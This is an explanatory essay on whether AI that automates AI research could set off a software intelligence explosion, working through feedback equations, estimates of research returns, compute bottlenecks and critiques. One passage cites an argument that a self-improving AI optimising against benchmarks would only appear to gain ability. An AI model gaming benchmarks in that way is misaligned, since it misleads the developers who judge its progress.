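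In the runs that succeeded, the probability of the correct answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved copies of the model, typically 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. At the same time, the model acquired new attention patterns, which determine which earlier words it draws on to predict the next one. To test whether these patterns caused the jump, the researchers transplanted them from the later copy into 16 of the earlier copy's attention heads, the components that produce the patterns. This closed most of the performance gap between the two copies, so the earlier copy already had nearly everything else it needed for the task.

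This result is a small-scale example of a missing insight, though it covers only one narrow skill in models of at most 410 million parameters. The role of luck in training the largest models is unknown because repeating the experiment on them would be extremely expensive.

An abrupt change in behaviour can also have a gradual cause. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found that small transformers often develop a partial solution during a long period without visible improvement. Their attention slowly moves towards the right pattern before performance suddenly rises. Gopalani and Hu also saw some of the same signs, such as repetitive output, early in the training of full language models. Measuring attention might therefore give a warning that test scores don't. For now, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), testing the behaviour of a partly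 trained model offers only limited assurance about the finished one.

Overall progress can be smooth even if a model learns each skill suddenly. Suppose a model learns 1,000 skills in a year, each instantly and at a random time. It learns about 83 in a typical month, usually give or take nine, so the total rises almost in a straight line. But if 300 of those skills depend on the same pattern, which the model hasn't learned yet, it gains all 300 when it learns that pattern. That is more than three months' worth of progress at once.

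## When would AI research that improves AI speed itself up?

AI that helps build better AI makes progress accelerate by itself only if research capacity grows fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding the next improvement. Each improvement adds to research capacity but also uses up one of the easier ideas. I. J. Good's 1965 argument left out this second effect. A *software intelligence explosion* is a self-sustaining acceleration driven by better software alone, with hardware and the number of human researchers held fixed.

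### The feedback equation

Most attempts to weigh the two effects start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, and leaving out a constant, it is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ.

A is software quality, such as how much work AI does with a given amount of computing. E is research effort, which can be thought of as the number of researchers. λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because researchers repeat one another's work or struggle to divide it up. β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find.

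Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, E^λ/A^β. With a fixed staff, this rate falls as software improves. If β is 1, for example, each doubling of software quality takes twice as long as the one before. AI companies have avoided such a slowdown partly by hiring, and the leading companies have roughly doubled their staff every year.

Full automation would replace hiring with something faster. Suppose AI can do every part of AI research as well as a person. The number of automated researchers is then the available computing power divided by the amount each one needs. If a better method halves that amount, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. Research effort therefore rises in proportion to software quality, or E = kA. Putting this into the equation gives

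dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β),

where c is a constant. The growth rate is now cA^(λ−β), which rises as software improves if λ is greater than β. The usual way to state this condition is that the *returns to research effort*, r = λ/β, must be above 1. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, growth slows.

The step from E to A is exact only if A measures how efficiently AI runs. Developers could instead use better methods to train a more capable model, which would give them smarter researchers rather than more of them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) assumes that effective research labour rises in proportion to these gains too, but calls the assumption potentially questionable. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) argues that the usual equation therefore models an "efficiency explosion" rather than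 the intelligence explosion itself. Ord treats the efficiency explosion as something of a lower bound, since AI could always work on becoming more intelligent when that was the better option.

If duplicated effort is ignored, r is also the number of times software quality doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, work through an example in which r is 3. For software quality to double, the total research ever done must grow by 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)). Each doubling therefore takes 26% more research than the last. But the workforce has doubled, so the work takes 1.26/2 = 63% as long. If the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

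If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 2.7 times as much research as the last. Even with twice the workforce, it takes 35% longer, so progress slows down. Progress can still be fast at first. In another of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. AI then makes about five years' worth of ordinary progress in the first year, one and a half years' worth in the second, and about one year's worth in the third.

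### From the threshold to a timetable

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would accelerate if estimates of past returns still applied after full automation. They average estimates from three areas of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The growth rate of software quality, A, is proportional to A^0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

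For the first doubling, they use a recent estimate that better software doubles the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. The time for nine doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) = about 17 months.

By then progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so what would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks. But the nine doublings take 17 months instead of the 40 they would take at today's pace, so the acceleration brings the result forward by only about two years.

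This timetable starts from the pace of today's mostly human teams, but a fully automated workforce would be much larger. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do what a human researcher does in a day. If a workforce of that size achieved the first doubling in one month instead of 4.5, progress would become another ten times faster in less than four months.

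The value of λ is a more serious problem, because 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. The estimates come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which itself calls a λ above 1 unrealistic. Ho and Whitfill hope that the data can still determine the ratio of λ to β, even if it can't determine either number separately. But the ratio determines only whether progress accelerates. How quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. If r stays at 1.39, the pace takes 23 months to increase tenfold when λ is 1, and 44 months when λ is 0.5.

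The same formula, with λ set to 1 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, gives very different timetables for different values of r:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 135% | never |
| 1 | 100% | never |
| 1.01 | 99% | 49 years |
| 1.07 | 96% | 7.6 years |
| 1.39 | 82% | 23 months |
| 2 | 71% | 14 months |
| 3 | 63% | 11 months |

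An r just above 1 technically produces an explosion, but one so slow that other changes would outweigh it. An estimate of r therefore has to be well above 1 to support a forecast of years of progress within months.

### How researchers estimate r

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates research, because r relates progress to research effort regardless of who does the work. The simplest method divides the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort, both on a logarithmic scale. If AI companies' software becomes three times as efficient each year while their staff grows 2.3-fold, r is ln(3)/ln(2.3), or about 1.3.

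Eth and Davidson collected estimates from several areas of computing, many of them from work by Epoch AI:

| Area | Central estimate of r | Main weakness as a guide to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | The programs did not use deep learning |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Usually does not use deep learning |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Measures the cost of training AI, not of running it |
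| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | Measures how much data AI needs, not how much computing |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | Usually do not use deep learning |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | Uses programming jobs and degrees to measure research effort |

Image recognition is the most relevant, and its estimate has a 90% interval of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson suggest that improvements made after the main training run could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that abilities that efficiency figures miss could plausibly raise it by another factor of two. Their best guess is therefore about 1 to 4, which they then lower to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while researchers had more computing power every year. These adjustments are large compared with the distance between the estimates and the threshold, and they rest mainly on judgement.

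Ho and Whitfill made newer estimates, measuring effort by the volume of published research. Their central values were 1.26 for computer vision (90% interval 0.73 to 2.09) and 1.89 for language models (1.07 to 3.21). For reinforcement learning, the interval ran from 0.38 to 2.71. Only the language-model interval lies entirely above 1.

They also tried measuring effort by OpenAI's staff and computing since late 2022. OpenAI's staff grew 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing grew 3.7-fold. If computing accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, the combined input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew roughly threefold a year, so r is about 0.96. Counting only staff would give 1.3, so whether r is above 1 depends on what counts as research effort. If companies couldn't add computing at all, this method would reduce every estimate by two-thirds, and all the central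 values would fall below 1.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates r at exactly 1 by comparing threefold yearly growth in efficiency with threefold yearly growth in effort. The paper had to assume the figure for effort, because AI companies don't publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI. That division may also be changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Total research effort may therefore be growing much faster than staff numbers. If so, r is lower than these calculations imply, unless software progress has sped up to match.

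The agreement between published estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. Chan and colleagues take their values from Ho and Whitfill's analysis for Epoch AI, Eth and Davidson relied heavily on earlier Epoch work, and both Eth and Davidson are among Chan's co-authors. The underlying data also have several problems that push r in different directions:

- Ideas cross between fields. Language models use residual connections, a design that owes much to research on computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves that research out. Effort in universities has probably grown more slowly than in AI companies, so including it would probably raise r.
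- Researchers know only the average rate of software progress in most areas, so they have to assume it was constant. The arrival of reasoning models may have broken that assumption.
- Past data credit researchers with gains that depended on growing training budgets, which makes r look too high.
- Most estimates measure the cost of training, whereas the size of an automated workforce depends on the cost of running AI. In image recognition the two fell at similar rates, halving every 16 and 15 months. It is unknown whether r is similar for both.
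- Most estimates leave out gains from better tools and from training after the main run, which makes r look too low.

The equation would still have problems with a better value of r. Economists have tested it on economies that grow by a few per cent a year, while an automated workforce might grow by orders of magnitude. It also places no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, couldn't produce infinite progress in five minutes. They recommend experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they achieve.

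### When AI can do only part of the research

The condition that r must exceed 1 applies after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition that can be checked earlier. They multiply r by how much capability rises when software becomes more efficient, and by how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. The loop sustains an acceleration if the product is above 1. Under full automation with E = kA, the two added quantities multiply to 1, so the condition reduces to r > 1.

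If r equals 1, their estimates imply that AI research speeds itself up only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15%. A rough calculation from engineers' reported speed-ups puts the actual increase at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. The feedback loop therefore has about 60% of the required strength, although Cunningham and colleagues find that it has been getting stronger.

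Tadepalli takes partial automation further by separating two kinds of improvement that the standard equation merges. That equation lets enough weak researchers replace any strong one, which Tadepalli points out would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford. In the model Tadepalli proposes, *capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing. People have to do the remaining tasks, and extra work on one task is a poor substitute for work on another.

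The table shows why both matter. It gives the model's research output as a multiple of what the human staff could produce alone, using Tadepalli's central assumption about how well one task can substitute for another (an elasticity of 0.61).

| AI's total working capacity | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the human staff | 4.3 | 11 |
| 100 times the human staff | 5.5 | 68 |

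If AI can do half the tasks, making it ten times as efficient raises output only from 4.3 to 5.5. Further efficiency gains could not raise output past 5.9, because people would still have to do the other half. Extending AI to 90% of tasks without making it more efficient raises output to 11. That is the most a workforce with eleven times the original capacity can produce, so automating the last tenth would add almost nothing. Extending AI to 90% of tasks and making it ten times as efficient raises output to 68.

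Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on the lower of two returns, which must be above 1. The efficiency return is the number of times AI's working capacity doubles when cumulative research doubles. The capability return is the number of times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles for the same increase in research. Acceleration can last even if AI never takes over all the research, as long as the human share keeps shrinking fast enough.

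#### Estimating the two returns

For efficiency, Tadepalli averages four published rates of improvement, giving the most weight to the cost of running open models, and gets about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first rate by the logarithm of the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Larger training runs account for part of that growth, so Tadepalli credits 46% of it to software. How much research each doubling automates depends on how much of the work consists of long tasks. Tadepalli estimates that share from the length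 of METR's test tasks and concludes that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The resulting estimate of capability returns is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

The 60% figure comes from only 15 tasks that took people longer than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. METR also designed its tasks to test AI, so they may not resemble an AI researcher's working week. When Tadepalli includes all tasks longer than one hour, the figure falls to 30%, which would reduce the capability returns to about 1.4. If tasks couldn't substitute for one another, the returns would fall to about 1.3. The condition would still be met with either change alone, but not with both.

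Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing six uncertain inputs at random from ranges based on published evidence:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs and on the model being right. Its main use is to show which inputs matter most.

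#### Why efficiency dominates the uncertainty

Efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all five other inputs would remove 24%. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

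One reason is that the central estimate for efficiency is so close to the threshold. A fall of about 6% would take it below 1, whereas capability returns could fall by two-thirds and still pass. The other reason is that estimates of efficiency progress disagree so widely. Dividing each by the same growth in staff gives:

| Estimate of efficiency progress | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|
| Running open models | 1.36 |
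| Training language models | 1.15 |
| Training image classifiers | 1.07 |
| Training language models, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 0.10 |

Dropping the last estimate, which excludes the transformer, and splitting its weight between the other two training estimates would raise the efficiency returns to about 1.2. But counting the computing used for experiments as part of research effort would lower the baseline to 0.8. Both choices are defensible, so a confident forecast in either direction is hard to justify.

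Even with returns of 1.2, progress would accelerate gradually by the standards of this debate. In the simpler equation, with λ at 1, it would take about three years for progress to become ten times as fast as it is today.

Tadepalli's model may also miss the most important kind of improvement. If AI became better than any person at choosing which research to pursue, the model would count that only as more efficient work on an existing task. The model can't describe full automation, because in it some tasks always remain for people. It also combines growth rates from different periods, since late 2022 for staff numbers and from April 2024 to November 2025 for running costs.

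### What the infinity in the equation means

If r stays above 1, software quality in the standard equation becomes infinite in a finite time. With Chan and colleagues' figures, this happens after about 19 months, less than two months after progress becomes ten times as fast as today.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen, since the equation would stop describing AI progress first. Some research steps have to follow others, and chips can run only so fast. A fixed stock of hardware can also run only a finite number of different programs, so there must be a best one. As software approached that limit, r would fall below 1 and eventually to zero. Similarly, an exponential curve can describe a population's growth well for many generations, even though the growth later levels off as food runs out. Ord argues that a hyperbolic curve could likewise fit AI progress for a short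 time but across a very large range of capability.

The size of that range depends on how far software could improve before approaching its limits. Eth and Davidson compare AI with the human brain, which by common estimates performs the equivalent of 10^24 arithmetic operations between birth and about age 30. The largest known training run used about 500 times as many. Training AI as efficiently as a person learns would therefore take about nine doublings in efficiency, the same number as in Chan and colleagues' calculation. The estimate for the brain is very rough, but the comparison gives some reason to think that the limits aren't close, especially since the brain is unlikely to be the most efficient design possible.

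Whether A reaches infinity also depends on the equation's form. Researchers usually make the speed of progress proportional to a power of A, and then any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord shows that with other forms, such as dA/dt = A log(A), A can grow faster than any exponential but stay finite at every date.

Whether infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time depends on how quickly the doubling time shrinks. If it halves each time, the total time is finite. If successive doublings take roughly 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, as Ord's equation implies, the total time grows without limit, even though the doublings become arbitrarily short.

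The curve without a singularity can be faster over the period that matters to forecasters. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on. Progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 13 months, compared with 17 in Chan and colleagues' calculation. The date on which an equation reaches infinity is therefore a poor guide to how soon progress becomes very fast.

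## What could slow or stop the feedback loop?

AI improves in rounds. An AI system helps find a better method, developers use the method to build a successor, and the successor then helps find a still better method. The standard feedback equation leaves out this delay by treating every software improvement as if it sped up research immediately. Ord calls the length of one round the *generation time* and argues that it largely determines how explosive the loop can become.

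Feedback between a microphone and a speaker also comes in rounds. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to return, so the volume rises in steps of that length. A continuous equation describes such short steps well enough. But a round of AI development can take months, and then the difference between stepwise and continuous growth matters. In Chan and colleagues' calculation of how progress might accelerate after full automation, the ninth doubling of software quality takes about two weeks, far less time than a large training run takes today.

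### How short can the rounds get?

Ord proves that capability can reach infinity on a definite date only if the rounds of the feedback loop take a finite total time and their gains add up without limit. If every round takes at least an hour, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, so capability stays finite however much each round adds. If each round takes half as long as the last, capability reaches infinity even if every round adds the same amount.

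The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described the simplest case in 1985. Suppose AI does all the research that makes computers faster, and the first doubling of their speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, and infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

Hans Moravec later showed that computer speed can reach infinity in a finite time without doubling every round. This happens if the second generation of computers is 4 times as fast as the first, the third 9 times, the fourth 16 times, and so on. If the first round takes two years, speed reaches infinity after about 3.3 years. If later generations are only 2, 3, 4 and so on times as fast as the first, the rounds shorten too slowly and the total time has no limit.

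Both models assume that engineers can design and manufacture a new generation of chips in an arbitrarily short time. With a minimum of three months per round, Solomonoff's process looks very different:

| Doublings completed | Years taken, no minimum | Years taken, three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 3.88 | 4 |
| 6 | 3.94 | 4.25 |
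| 10 | 3.996 | 5.25 |

Without the minimum, speed would become infinite after four years. With it, computers are 32 times as fast at that point as at the start, and their speed doubles every quarter from then on, a 16-fold gain each year.

Growth can still be faster than exponential if each round multiplies speed by more than the last. If four quarterly rounds multiply computer speed by 2, 4, 8 and 16, computers become 1,024 times as fast over the year, compared with 16 times if each round only doubled their speed. Ord considers this kind of growth, which outpaces any exponential but never reaches infinity, the default outcome of an explosive loop once the length of rounds is taken into account.

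However, such growth requires large software gains in each round. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that better software already doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. Doubling it every three months would be only 1.5 times as fast. To reach ten times today's pace with three-month rounds, the software gains in each round would have to make training about 100 times as efficient.

Some rounds can be shorter. Ord notes that an AI can take just seconds to redesign its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. But a better scaffold improves only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so these rapid rounds would probably run out of improvements unless something else also changed.

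### The computing needed for experiments

Researchers need computing power to test new AI methods, so a million automated researchers with no chips for experiments might achieve little. Tadepalli's model, in which about half the simulations ended in an explosion, leaves out this bottleneck.

The effect depends on how well labour can substitute for computing. Extra researchers could design experiments more carefully or work out which ones aren't worth running. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. A common formula for research effort is

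effort = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

K is computing for experiments, L is labour, and γ is the weight on computing. Extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing when σ is above 1, but computing sets a ceiling on total effort when σ is below 1. The table shows how much total effort grows when labour increases but computing doesn't, with the two weighted equally.

| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
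|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 100-fold | 1.98-fold | 10-fold | 30-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 1.998-fold | 32-fold | 266-fold |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derived the conditions for an explosion when hardware is fixed. The conditions depend on σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in AI research. If σ is above 1, the returns to research effort, r, must exceed 1, which is the usual condition. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1. With a weight of one-third, r would have to exceed 3, which is above most published estimates. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could cause an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly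 implausible.

One study tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies respond to such a change by buying much more computing per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. This method gave σ = 2.58, which does not rule out an explosion in AI capability.

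But the experiments that matter may also have grown. If a method has to work in the largest models, researchers need to test it close to that scale. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced the amount of computing with the number of near-frontier experiments it could pay for. Each of these experiments had become more expensive, even relative to wages, because the largest models grew faster than the price of computing fell. With this change, their estimate of σ dropped to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

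The data can't settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess many of the inputs. They assumed every company always used one-third as much computing for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. An Epoch AI estimate for the same year, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, puts 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing into experiments and 10% into final training runs. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research. Assuming the wrong ratio could bias the results if the true ratio changed over the decade, but not if it stayed constant. The near-frontier estimate is especially fragile, because a constant ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

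More efficient software wouldn't necessarily relieve the computing shortage. It reduces the computing each experiment needs, but it also lets the developer train a more capable frontier model with the same chips, and testing a method at that new frontier takes as much computing as before. Learning more from small experiments would help more. If AI became much better than people at predicting large-scale results from small-scale ones, the same chips could support many more useful tests. But small-scale results can be misleading, as with the transformer, whose advantage over older designs was modest in small runs and grew with scale.

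Developers could also buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic feedback loop in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more computing, which produces better AI. This loop could sustain an acceleration even where software alone could not, but it would run only as fast as companies can build chip factories, power stations and data centres.

### Weak links

The same reasoning applies to every task that AI can't yet do. Charles Jones, whose 1995 model underlies the feedback equation, compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies this idea to the American economy and finds that the productivity of machines has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of workers on the same kind of task. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly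 improving people to rapidly improving machines. It accounts for about half of past economic growth, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a talk on the paper.

Despite that history, the forecasts are modest, because the tasks that still need people limit the gains from automating the rest. If software makes up 2% of the economy and can't replace anything else, an infinite supply of it would make the economy only about 2% richer. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes figures from Jones and Tonetti's paper in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion becomes detectable after 2100. According to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, mainly because automation could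 happen earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow.

These forecasts cover a whole economy, including building sites and hospitals. AI research involves fewer kinds of work, nearly all of it on computers, so its weak links may disappear much sooner. How they disappear also matters. In a hypothetical research project, ten steps each take a person ten days, and AI can do any step it has mastered in almost no time.

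| Steps AI can do | Days the project takes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – |
| 5 | 50 | 2-fold |
| 8 | 20 | 5-fold |
| 9 | 10 | 10-fold |
| 10 | almost none | very large |

Suppose a project has ten equally long steps, and each takes almost no time once AI automates it. If AI automates one step a year, the project speeds up only twofold in the first five years, then fivefold over the next four, and by far the most in the tenth. Jones (2026) likewise argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can't accelerate until AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. This is a good argument against an early acceleration, but it also implies a sharper one later. The small effect of automating the first half of the steps would be a poor guide to the effect of automating the last.

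Jones adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI without delaying its dangers. Breaking one link is enough to break a chain, so an AI that is superhuman only at software could still do great damage by hacking the financial system.

### Retraining

Some improvements work on an existing model, but many require developers to train a new one. There is little public information on how long this takes. In a November 2026 comment on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) put outside estimates for the largest training runs at three to four months and inferred a gap of five to six months between two recent OpenAI models. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that rounds of the feedback loop that include a full training run currently take several months.

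Developers can use a more efficient training method to train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in less time. Suppose each round doubles training efficiency and a run now takes four months. If developers use the whole gain to improve the model, every run still takes four months. If they split the gain evenly, each model gets about 1.4 times as much effective compute as the last and its run is about 29% shorter, so even infinitely many runs would take less than 14 months in total.

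Ord recounts that Eth and Davidson considered a loop in which AI keeps shortening the training of its successors. They did not suggest that it could go on for ever. Developers also have to prepare data, test the finished model and fix any problems. If those steps took a month, each round would take at least a month, even if training were instant.

Retraining is therefore an obstacle to infinitely fast progress but not necessarily to very fast progress. It also makes improvement look more abrupt to outsiders. A developer that collects many new methods during a six-month training run and puts them all into the next model will release one large improvement instead of many small ones.

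### Experiments in the physical world

Greater intelligence does not make cells divide or bridges age any faster. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated AI agents that make discoveries by testing hypotheses one at a time. Even an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish in a "physical" domain, compared with 9.4 in a digital one.

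Most of this difference follows from the set-up, because Luuk made each physical test take 100 times as long. The simulation is more useful as an illustration than as evidence of how slow real experiments must be. Laboratories can also run many tests at once, although this doesn't help when each test depends on the result of the last.

Improving AI software does not require a wet laboratory, so physical experiments limit the feedback loop mainly where it depends on hardware. Ord estimates that developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades.

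Bottlenecks may matter more for what a self-improving AI can do outside AI research. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that an isolated AI improving itself against benchmarks would only appear to approach superintelligence, because its gains would not carry over outside the laboratory. In Reed's view, superhuman ability in other fields would depend on using AI there and collecting data. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish a "narrow" acceleration, in tasks such as programming and mathematics whose results are easy to check, from a broad one. But they point out that a narrow system might discover a way of learning from far fewer examples, which could quickly make the acceleration broad.

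### Is the loop too weak?

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam argues that these obstacles together prevent the loop from sustaining itself. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects extremely rapid progress by the standards of nearly any other technology. But he calculates that, on the best current data, the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to keep itself going, "let alone run away".

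Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises the argument that OpenAI's data show AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, that each further gain in capability should speed up research by less than the one before, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing and money. Naam also saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating. Smith adds that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that it had accelerated, but that each unit of progress required increasing research spending.

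Naam's chart of the loop's strength appears to draw on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own estimate of the shortfall is much smaller: a gain in research productivity of 9% per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against the 15% required. The 9% comes from Anthropic's engineers, who reported a fourfold speed-up from AI that had improved by 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the speed-up, and the size of the shortfall depends heavily on by how much:

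| True speed-up over 16 points | Gain per point | How much stronger the loop would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 9% | 1.7 times |
| 2-fold | 4% | 3.5 times |
| 1.6-fold | 3% | 5 times |
| 1.3-fold | 1.6% | 9 times |

With the same 15% threshold, Naam's range corresponds to AI making research about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence, since speeding up engineers' work raises total research output by a smaller factor.

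The best reply is that these calculations average over a period when AI was only starting to do research tasks. The loop's strength isn't constant, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising. If it doubled every year, a fivefold shortfall would disappear in 2.3 years and a tenfold one in 3.3. The weak-links argument gives some reason to expect this strengthening, because each newly automated task adds more to research output when fewer human tasks remain. Naam's figures are therefore better evidence against an explosion already under way than against one later this decade.

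In November Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) also compared forecasts with AI's performance inside companies. It uses data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which measures how coding agents are changing the company's research, and similar data that Google published earlier. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the length extrapolated from METR's time horizons is 33 times the length measured at OpenAI and 41 times the length measured at Google.

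Such large ratios correspond to fairly short delays if AI keeps improving exponentially. At the 131-day doubling time that Tadepalli uses, a 33-fold shortfall is a delay of about 22 months. Naam's stronger point is that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, real research will keep falling further behind the benchmarks, but four months is a short time from which to infer a trend.

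The claim that progress had not accelerated has become harder to defend since September. Smith reports that METR found an acceleration at Anthropic and guessed that AI caused about 80% of it, though the analysis relies on data Anthropic hasn't published.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, doubts that AI's present weakness at research is a good guide to the near future. In an essay that Smith quotes, he points out that leading models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics because developers can check the answers and let AI practise thousands of times. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel accepts that today's models lack some learning abilities and that this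 limits their productivity.

The comparison with mathematics is strongest for tasks such as making a program run faster, where a computer can check the result in minutes. It is weaker for new training methods that must be tested in large models, because each test may take weeks and thousands of chips, so AI can't practise thousands of times. Whether AI research follows the same path as mathematics depends partly on how much researchers can learn from small experiments, which is unclear from Whitfill and Wu's data.

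At a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, experts disagreed about whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or plateau. According to the workshop report, new evidence may not reconcile them, because they start from different assumptions about how AI research works. Ord gives a mathematical reason for similar caution about new evidence. Whether a feedback loop runs away depends on its behaviour over the whole range of capability, and measurements can cover only the part that AI has already passed through.

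### Delay, speed and size

Ord expects an intelligence explosion to pass through several phases. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds of improvement get shorter and growth accelerates. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles at a much faster exponential rate. Capability finally levels off as AI approaches some upper limit.

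| Limit | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Tasks that only people can do | Delays the start |
| Opposition to data centres and regulation of AI | Delays the start |
| Minimum length of a round, including retraining | Caps the speed |
| Computing for experiments, if labour can't replace it | Caps the speed, and may prevent an explosion |
| Physical experiments | Caps the speed in hardware and in fields outside computing |
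| Methods that work only in larger training runs | Caps the size until developers add computing |
| Limits of data, algorithms and chips | Caps the size |

Opposition to data centres is already having some effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count by The Economist of at least 20 American projects cancelled because of local resistance in the first three months of 2026.

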